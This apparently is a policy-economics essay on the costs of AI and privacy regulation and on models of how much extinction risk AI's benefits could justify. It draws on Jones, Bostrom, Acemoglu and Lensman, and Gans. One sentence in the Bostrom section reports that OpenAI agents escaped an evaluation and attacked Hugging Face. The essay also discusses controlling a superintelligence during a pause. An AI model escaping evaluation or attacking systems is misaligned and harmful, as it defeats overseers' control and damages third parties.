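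Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU or UK. Some new models went only to selected organisations, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI concludes that American security policy may now keep more frontier AI from Europeans than European regulation does. Its report has not been formally peer reviewed and relies on public information to explain the delays. Companies that want looser privacy rules have a reason to blame those rules for a delay.

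John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take delayed access into account when they design AI rules. This is reasonable advice, but the study doesn't estimate what Europeans gained in privacy while they waited.

### What the GDPR did to firms

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, estimated the GDPR's effects on business by comparing companies in 61 countries that were more and less exposed to the European market. Exposed companies lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were relatively unaffected. One would expect this pattern if much of the cost of compliance is fixed.

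European firms also cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% under the GDPR, relative to similar American firms, according to *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which used records from a large cloud-computing provider. Firms responded as they would be expected to if data had become 20% more expensive. Part of this reduction was intended, since the GDPR requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. Storing less data is a loss only if the data would have been worth more to the firm and its customers than the privacy was to the people it described.

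Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they had got from apps, which implies that the missing apps were not mostly junk or dependent on users' data. The model values apps by how much people use them, though, so the estimate leaves out any benefit from better privacy.

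Investors seem to have pulled back as well. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that young European technology firms closed fewer funding rounds and raised less money than American ones after the GDPR took effect. This finding covers only the short run, and investors who wait for a new law to become clearer may come back later.

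These studies mostly agree despite using different data and methods, so only strong evidence could show that the GDPR had no economic cost. Estimates of what firms spent on compliance vary much more. In surveys that Renda and colleagues collected, they range from about €5,000 for most small firms in Dublin to more than $100,000 for three-quarters of those in another sample. Such surveys may include privacy work that firms would have done anyway, and they don't account for apps that developers never built because of the GDPR.

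### Does regulation explain Europe's innovation gap?

Tomić and Dragičević reach a much more favourable conclusion about EU regulation. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare innovation before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act, and found no absolute fall in EU patenting after any of them.

In one study of the GDPR, European patents in privacy technology, such as encryption, grew by 23% while American ones grew by 47%. The ranking reverses among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which the study treats as a sign of quality. These patents grew by 71% in the EU and 44% in the US. The study suggests that regulation reduced low-value filings while better ones continued. But this filter selects for international collaboration, which is an imperfect sign of quality.

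They also compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar trend before the law. This is a standard way to estimate what would have happened without the law. For the GDPR, the best mix was 70% the United States and 30% Japan. Privacy technology's share of European patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than in the synthetic EU. To judge whether this could be chance, they repeated the exercise for each of the 11 comparison countries, as if that country had adopted the law. The UK, one of the 11, is a poor comparison because it was still in the EU when the GDPR took effect. The EU's result ranked third out of 12, which gives a p-value of 3/12, or 0.25.

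That doesn't meet the usual standard of 0.05 for evidence of harm, but no result could have. With 12 cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08, even if the GDPR had done more damage than anything seen in the other 11 countries. Missing the 0.05 standard therefore doesn't show that the law was harmless.

The finding that draws most attention comes from a separate calculation, which asks why the EU spends a smaller share of its GDP on research and development than the US. Using data for 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, Tomić and Dragičević attribute 1.7% of the gap to regulatory stringency, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. Fragmented capital markets account for 51%, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. (The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

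If regulation explains about 2% of the gap, weakening regulation would do little to close the gap. But the calculation measures regulation with the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which tracks how far a country's rules restrict competition, for example through licensing or state ownership. The index doesn't measure privacy or AI law, so a country could pass the GDPR with little change in its score.

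Listing the causes separately also hides how one may work through another. If strict data rules kept software companies from growing in Europe, the EU would have a smaller high-tech sector, and the calculation would attribute the damage to the mix of industries instead of regulation. The 2% is therefore at most an estimate of regulation's direct effect with the economy's structure held fixed. Even so, it makes it hard to believe that Europe lags simply because of red tape in general.

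The study's evidence is weakest on the AI Act itself. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act to the Commission's proposal in April 2021, and compare patents from that year with those from 2016 to 2020. European AI patents grew by 98% and American ones by 79%. Companies had no duties under the Act in 2021, so the comparison could at most show how they reacted to the prospect of regulation. The EU was also spending heavily on AI research and chips, and the researchers found that this support rose so closely with the regulation that they couldn't separate their effects.

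Patent counts leave out much of what critics worry about. Many software firms rely on secrecy or speed to protect their work and never file a patent. The counts also don't show start-ups that fail to find investors or products that companies decide not to launch in Europe. In privacy technology, a burden on firms may even appear as a rise in patents. When a law obliges firms to protect data, they may invent better encryption, and the extra patents then reflect compliance work as well as progress.

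Comparing European with American firms can also miss a rule's effects. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to foreign companies that serve customers in the EU, so a rule that slowed Google and a German rival equally would create no gap between them. The researchers' test for a brain drain misses people who have already left Europe. They found that American companies' AI patents list few inventors living in the EU, and take this as evidence against the claim that America captures European talent. But an engineer who has moved from Paris to California counts as an American inventor in these data.

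### How far privacy law is a guide to safety law

The 8% fall in profits and the loss of a third of apps are not a sound forecast for frontier safety rules, because the GDPR is much broader. It applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, from a multinational to a dentist's practice. It also restricts what many AI companies can use to train models, since much of the text and images they want contains personal data. A duty to test a finished model for dangerous abilities applies to a handful of companies and does not restrict their training data.

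Of the GDPR's effects, uncertainty seems the most likely to recur under AI regulation. If the difference between the UK and the EU is mostly due to enforcement, a frontier AI rule with undefined terms and unpredictable regulators could cause much longer delays than the paperwork alone would. For example, a law that requires developers to prevent "unreasonable" risk might lead a cautious company to wait for official guidance. Clear tests and a fixed deadline for the regulator's answer would reduce such delays, though a developer can prepare for a clear test without making its model safer in other ways.

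No one seems to have measured the cost of California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. As a hypothetical example, a company with $500 million in revenue that needed ten extra employees to comply, at $300,000 each, would spend $3 million a year, or 0.6% of its revenue. The share would be far smaller for the largest developers. SB 53 doesn't make companies wait for approval, so there is no obvious reason to expect long delays.

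SB 53's effect on model releases will be hard to measure even with more years of data. GovAI could compare the EU with the United States because companies launch models in one before the other. But developers generally release a model across the whole United States at once, so if SB 53 delayed a launch by a month, Texans would wait as long as Californians, and researchers would have no unaffected state to compare with California.

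## How much catastrophic risk would the benefits justify?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on both how much would be lost by waiting and how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each worked out answers to the second question for the most extreme case, in which AI brings either enormous gains or human extinction. Jones mainly weighs extinction against higher consumption, and Bostrom weighs it against longer lives. Depending on the assumptions, the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking ranges from almost zero to almost 100%.

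### When to switch off a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* but has a chance *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. Consumption then rises to e^(*gT*) times its starting level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that any survivors stay at the new level of consumption for ever.

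Suppose society is deciding whether to run the AI for one more year. That would raise consumption in every later year by *g*. It would also wipe out all those years with probability *δ*. To compare the two, let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The expected loss is then *δ* × *v*, and society should carry on as long as this is smaller than *g*. It should stop when

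*v* = *g* / *δ*

Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally. Formally, *v* = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u*(*c*) is the utility of living for a year with consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra dollar. Dividing by *u*′(*c*) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by *c* converts dollars into years of consumption.

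For the United States today, Jones puts *v* at about 6. He starts from a value of a statistical life of around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. This value is what people are willing to pay for small cuts in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. It makes each year worth $250,000, about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. A year of life is worth more than the spending in it because the last dollar someone spends benefits her much less than the first.

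Jones sets the growth rate *g* at 10%, five times the usual American rate. If the annual risk *δ* is 1%, the first year of use brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should switch the AI on. If *δ* is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never use it. The answer changes at a risk of 1.67% a year, where the expected loss equals the gain.

Once the AI is running, the time to stop depends on how quickly *v* rises as people get richer. That depends on the curvature of utility, *γ* (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. With today's consumption set to 1, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4 and people are about 55 times as rich as today. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years. If *γ* is 2, every doubling adds half as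 much as the one before, and *v* equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer.

| *γ* | Years of use if *δ* is 1% | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction | Years of use if *δ* is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

Jones describes both values of *δ* as "completely made up", and nobody can tell a yearly extinction risk of 1% from one of 2%. How much this matters depends on *γ*. With *γ* at 1, society would choose four decades of explosive growth at the lower risk and none at the higher. With *γ* at 2 or 3, it would use AI for a few years or not at all, so it would be cautious either way.

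A growth rate of 10% is also a very optimistic assumption about AI. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, the top of the range Furman cites, the same rule would allow a yearly extinction risk of only one in 600. At 0.1 points, the bottom of his range, it would allow one in 6,000. Today's AI could still meet that limit, since a system that adds so little to growth may pose a far smaller risk. Jones expects larger gains to come with greater danger, because an AI capable of transforming the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

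### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Some economists have considered a singularity, in which AI makes consumption grow without limit in a finite time. In Jones's model, if *γ* is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so society would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity. Jones finds this result unappealing and points out that a large economic literature uses values of *γ* above 1.

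When *γ* is 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would give 7, only a sixth more. A society whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever should therefore accept a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, to get infinite consumption. Jones's cut-off is half that, 7.1%, because the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and close part of the gap anyway. When *γ* is 3, infinite consumption gives a utility of only 6.5, and the cut-off falls to 2.6%.

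This result depends on a ceiling that nobody has observed. Economists can study how people trade money against risk at ordinary incomes, but they have to assume the same curve holds for people thousands of times richer. The curve also covers only the value of having more of what people already buy. If AI offered something that money can't buy today, such as another hundred years of life, diminishing returns to consumption would be a poor guide to its value.

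### What longer lives would change

Jones therefore adds a second benefit. AI might halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept in each case.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
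|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of the increase at *γ* = 2 or 3 comes from longer life. Jones discounts future years by 1% annually and assumes a 1% chance of dying each year, so a person's future is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of life today. Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25%. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

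Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones repeats the singularity calculation with a much lower discount rate and *γ* at 2. If AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives, the cut-off falls from 7% to 3%, since extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from the population growing faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a 50% risk.

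These high figures assume that a society rejecting AI today will never get the longer lives. If it could have them 50 years later, from a safer AI or ordinary medicine, a patient planner would compare the risk of extinction with the loss of 50 years of better health and accept far less risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk further, and says his calculations apply from that point.

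### How much to spend on lowering the risk

The 2024 model leaves out money spent on safety. Jones considered such spending in 2025 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and compared AI with Covid-19. The United States reduced economic activity by about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that high, so Jones argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

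Jones starts from what people would pay to avoid their own deaths. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, a little more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. Whether spending that much is worthwhile depends on how far it would lower the risk. Under most of the combinations of assumptions he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations.

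By a rough calculation, a programme costing 1% of American GDP a year for a decade would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost about $330 billion a year, or $3.3 trillion in total, and valuing the lives of the country's 340 million people at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion. If the risk is 1%, the programme has to remove a tenth of it. If the risk is 0.05%, even removing all of it would not justify the cost.

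With $3.4 quadrillion at stake, almost any compliance cost looks small. The hypothetical company that spends $3 million a year complying with SB 53 would justify that cost by lowering the chance of extinction by only about one in a billion. The method is weak when officials apply it to a particular rule, because nobody can tell a reduction of one in a billion from no reduction at all. The value of a statistical life, which governments also use for ordinary safety rules, comes from choices about small risks, and people may not pay ten times as much to avoid a risk ten times as large.

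### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life rather than consumption. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from a "person-affecting" perspective that includes only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison that critics of AI companies often make.

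In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence that cured ageing could give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, life expectancy is 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the AI kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

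which holds for any *x* below 97%.

He has warned forum readers that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis could be highly misleading. The calculation identifies the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and it leaves out, among other things, the possibility that people value their first 40 years more than their last 40. His later models adjust for some of this.

The 97% figure is very sensitive to discounting. The table's undiscounted figures are Bostrom's. The others apply his formula for discounted life-years to the same choice between launching now and never launching.

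| Yearly discount rate | Highest worthwhile risk if AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | Highest worthwhile risk if AI raises it to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 33% |
| 1% | 69% | 24% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% |

At a 3% discount rate, a year of life in the 2120s is worth only about a twentieth as much as a year today, so most of the 1,400 years hardly count. The table also helps explain why Bostrom's figure is so much higher than Jones's. Jones discounts at 1% and has AI double life expectancy, whereas Bostrom's simple model doesn't discount and has AI multiply life expectancy by 35.

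Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns to extra years of life. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although the gamble leaves life expectancy unchanged. Using a curvature of 0.26, which he takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, where simple counting would make them worth 35 times as much. By itself, this lowers the cut-off only from 97% to about 93%. (Jones's *γ* measures something different, the diminishing value of consumption.)

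### How long to wait for safer AI

A government can also postpone superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Waiting a year exposes the average person in Bostrom's model to a 2.5% chance of dying of something else, since she has 40 years left. It also lowers the risk of extinction at launch. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which society should stop waiting:

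*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If that work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and *P* is 19%, so by this formula the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. Waiting another year would cut that risk by about two percentage points, but there would also be about a 2% chance that a given person would die during the wait but would have survived an immediate launch.

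The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the resulting delays for many combinations of risk and progress. The table gives some of them, with the delay under a 3% discount rate in brackets.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk of 20% at the start | Risk of 50% at the start | Risk of 80% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
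| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Without discounting, launching immediately is often best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little and people keep dying. With a 3% discount rate, the best delay is decades long when progress is slow and the risk is high. Bostrom says the best delays are mostly modest, which is true of much of the table but not of these cases. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% and safety research is making very little progress could use the same model to argue for a pause of almost 30 years.

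Bostrom then distinguishes the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and releasing it. He argues that safety researchers could learn much more once they had the real system to study. He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after that point, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then slowing down before using it.

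The assumed rates largely determine this result. Together they cut the risk by nearly half in the first 16 months, which is about the length of the best pause in many of the scenarios (1.3 years). If researchers found the finished system as hard to understand as its predecessors, there would be less reason to hurry to build it. The advice also assumes that the developer can control the system during the pause. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an evaluation, so a pause before release doesn't remove every danger.

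In a further version, developers test the system as they improve it and launch earlier or later depending on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on average in both, but only if decision-makers act on the tests. (The wider economics of learning about harm before adopting a technology raises further questions.)

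### Does it matter if humanity ends?

Jones and Bostrom, in their main calculations, both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, and that this could justify lower cut-offs. Readers of Bostrom's paper objected that, by his reasoning, society should be as willing to launch an AI that was certain to kill a fifth of humanity as one with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. He replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were equivalent.

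In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects above all to Bostrom's exclusion of future generations, whose welfare Bostrom's earlier work helped make a central concern in discussions of extinction. Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view.

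The exclusion makes a large difference if future people count fully. Suppose that humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 years at its present size, that each future year of life counts as much as a present one, and that AI wouldn't make future people better off. Extinction would then eliminate an extra 10,000 years of life for each person alive now, and the 97% cut-off would fall to 12%. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, the cut-off would fall to 0.14%. Bostrom would dispute the first assumption, since he thinks humanity faces growing dangers from other technologies. But he cites his own work from 2003, in which he found that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk.

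Milder concern for the future lowers the cut-off less. If people valued humanity's survival only as much as their own remaining lives, the cut-off would be 94% without discounting. With a 3% discount rate, it would drop from 44% to 28%. The critics are therefore right that the moral assumption can reverse the conclusion, but someone who cares a little about future generations and doesn't discount her own distant future could still accept a very large risk.

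How much people actually care about future generations is an open question. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another pointed to rules for nuclear waste that cover centuries into the future. Bostrom argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critic agreed, but said that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it leaves a wide range of defensible positions between equal weight and indifference.

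Jan Kulveit, another critic in the discussion, argued that even living people have interests beyond how long they live, since many want their children to survive them and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that his paper discusses concern for relatives, and that concern about the end of the world belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. This reply is weak because if a living woman wants humanity to outlast her, extinction defeats one of her own wishes, and a calculation about existing people should include that wish.

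### Who gains, who bears the risk and who decides

Extinction would kill everyone, but the benefits would be worth more to some people than to others. Jones's formula implies that poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption improves their lives more. With *γ* at 2 and AI-driven growth of 10%, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

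Age matters in a similar way in Bostrom's model. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year. By his formula, an 80-year-old with eight years left should want to launch immediately, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. The view that living far beyond 70 adds little to a life would favour the young and a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view because AI might remove the illness and loneliness that now make old age hard.

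These arguments assume that poor and sick people would receive the benefits. In Jones's model, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If AI raised total consumption by 10% a year but a typical household's by only 3%, the highest yearly risk that household should accept would fall from 1.67% to 0.5%. Bostrom's calculation likewise assumes that everyone would live longer. People who couldn't get the treatment would face the full risk of extinction and gain no extra years, so longer life wouldn't justify any extinction risk for them. The case for moving fast to help the worst off therefore depends on health systems and politics, which neither model includes.

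Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everybody on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the developers of superintelligence should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that people would give it. He expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000.

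Bostrom describes his analysis as a study of tradeoffs that doesn't by itself support any policy. On consent, he told forum readers that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but that someone can still work out the odds to inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but a poor defence of the surgery analogy, because people who refused the risk from AI would be exposed to it along with everyone who accepted it.

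Consent is also a problem for a pause. A woman with a fatal illness who would gladly accept the risk of an early launch has not agreed to wait ten years for a safer AI, and she may die before it arrives. Häggström's majority vote would let others make that choice for her, just as an early launch would let others risk the lives of people who wanted to wait.

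## When does it pay to slow adoption and learn first?

Jones and Bostrom mostly take the chance of disaster as given and ask whether the risk is worth taking. For many uses of AI, nobody knows yet whether the technology does serious harm, and people will probably know more in five years than they do today. That is a reason to wait, but only if people would learn something while waiting and couldn't simply stop using AI once the harm appeared. Economists who have modelled this choice give opposite advice, largely because they assume different things about those two conditions.

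### Why adoption should start slowly and speed up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be a disaster. Mass unemployment, AI-aided cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy would all count as disasters, as would extinction.

In the model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology is disastrous with probability *μ*. If it is, the damage has a chance *λ* of starting in any given year. Sectors that adopted the technology then try to switch back, but each gets stuck with probability *η* and suffers the damage forever. Each year without damage makes a disaster look less likely, so *μ* falls.

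A sector should adopt once this year's gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*h* − 1) × *N* / (*r* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, *r* is the discount rate, and *h* is the damage as a multiple of the new output. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses for ever, which is the output it could have had from the old technology plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

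Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% chance of disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear, and a 50% chance of getting stuck with the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The other dates in the table come from applying their rule to the same numbers.

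| Extra growth from the new technology | First sector adopts | Half of all sectors have adopted | All sectors have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 1.8 points a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption speeds up in both cases. With 0.6 points of extra growth, the first half of the economy takes 17 years to adopt and the second half takes eight. Adoption accelerates because the expected loss is proportional to *μ*, the chance of disaster. When *μ* halves, a sector can tolerate more than twice as much net damage, so each further fall in *μ* allows more sectors to adopt than the last.

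Surprisingly, it can be better to adopt a more powerful technology more slowly. In the table, the faster-growing technology gets its first users sooner but takes 16 years longer to reach everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, as it would if better language models wrote better disinformation. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so permanent damage matters more relative to a short delay.

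This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4%, the 3.8% growth of the more powerful technology almost cancels out discounting, and permanent damage counts as much as 500 years of damage at today's level. At 5%, the more powerful technology would reach every sector in about year 32 under the same rule, and the less powerful one in about year 36. The paradox also disappears in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. There, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster, although adoption should still be gradual.

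The adoption dates are just as sensitive to the speed of learning. If a disaster would become apparent in an average of five years instead of 20, the technology with 0.6 percentage points of extra growth could reach every sector by about year 21. A government that wants to avoid long delays therefore has a reason to pay for better detection of harm.

### Why private firms adopt too fast

A firm that considers only its own losses will adopt too early. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, the most harmful sector does damage worth five times its output, but its firms bear losses of only about 2.2 times output. With 0.6 points of extra growth, they would adopt in about year 31, although waiting until year 43 would be best for society.

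A tax on using the technology can close this gap if it equals the expected damage that falls on others. The formula gives a tax of 99% of output for that sector at the start, which amounts to a ban. The tax falls to 14% by year 43, after decades without a disaster. The right tax differs between sectors because it depends on how much damage falls on others and how easily firms can switch back.

Setting a separate tax for each sector requires information that governments rarely have. A single tax for all sectors delays adoption everywhere but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media, where AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax high enough to deter the platforms would delay adoption in hospitals and factories for even longer.

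Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest banning adoption in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk has fallen far enough. Other sectors may adopt whenever they like. To choose which sectors to restrict, a regulator needs only a rough idea of where the worst harms lie. They think their result supports the EU's approach of setting stricter rules for high-risk uses, and add that governments should update such rules as they learn more.

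### What if only use reveals the harm?

In the slower-growing case, no sector uses the new technology for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9%. This assumes that society can learn about a technology that nobody is using. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they leave learning through early use for future work.

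Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks their advice depends on this assumption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, distinguishes "lab learning", in which time and testing reveal harm, from learning by doing, in which only use reveals it. Under learning by doing, a government that waits a year while nobody uses the technology will know no more about its harms than before.

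Schools are a good test case because both sides use education as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans argues that laboratory tests can't show how students and teachers will adapt. Suppose an AI tutor would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, with a 20% chance that it also does $40 billion of damage a year. A government decides whether to use it this year and again next year, with no discounting. Each year of use is worth $10 billion minus 20% of $40 billion, or $2 billion on average. The table gives the expected value over both years, assuming that the relevant kind of learning always reveals any harm by the end of the first year.

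| Can schools stop using it? | What reveals the harm? | All schools adopt now | All schools wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Testing | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Yes | Only use | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| No | Testing | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| No | Only use | $4 billion | $2 billion |

If schools can stop using the tutor later, they should adopt it now. They gain $2 billion on average in the first year, and in the second they keep using it only if it is safe, which gives them an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion. If they can't stop, adopting now gains them an average of $2 billion in each year. Waiting is then better if testing reveals the harm, as Acemoglu and Lensman argue, and worse if only using the tutor does, as Gans argues.

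When the technology looks worth adopting on present evidence and use reveals no more than testing does, the government should wait if

*μλη* × (*d* − *b*) > *b* − *μd*

where *b* is the yearly benefit, *d* is the yearly damage, *λ* is the chance that a year of testing reveals the harm, and *η* is the chance that schools can't stop. The left side is the loss that waiting is expected to prevent, and the right side is the gain it gives up. In the example, waiting is better only if *λ* × *η* exceeds one third. A 50% chance that tests find the harm and a 50% chance of getting stuck would not be enough.

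Learning by doing can even justify adopting a technology that looks harmful. If the tutor might do $60 billion of damage instead of $40 billion, the first year has an expected loss of $2 billion. But if schools can stop using it, they learn from that year whether to continue, and that information is worth $8 billion.

A trial in some schools may be better than adoption in all or none. Gans assumes that use in a tenth of schools has only a one in ten chance of revealing the harm. Under that assumption, the best plan in the last row of the table is to start with two-thirds of schools, which has an expected value of $4.7 billion. (These figures use the payoff formulas in his 2024 manuscript, because some of its printed solutions don't follow from them.) If a pilot in a tenth of schools had a 90% chance of revealing the harm, it would be worth $7.1 billion, almost as much as a perfect laboratory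 test. Gans's Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

A pilot in a school can measure exam results, but pilots work less well for harms that appear only at scale. A trial in one town can't show what AI would do to the national job market. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists job losses, misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that researchers can hardly assess without real deployment.

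Gans's argument is much weaker for catastrophes. A school system can survive a bad year and then change course, but if the first clear evidence of danger is mass death, it comes too late to be useful. Gans mostly discusses harms with recent precedents, such as misinformation and job losses.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Regulators will usually learn from both testing and use, and companies will know things that regulators don't. For this situation, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose capping how far a company may scale up a technology by each date. "Scale" could mean the number of users or the capability of a model. The company may go as slowly as it likes below the cap.

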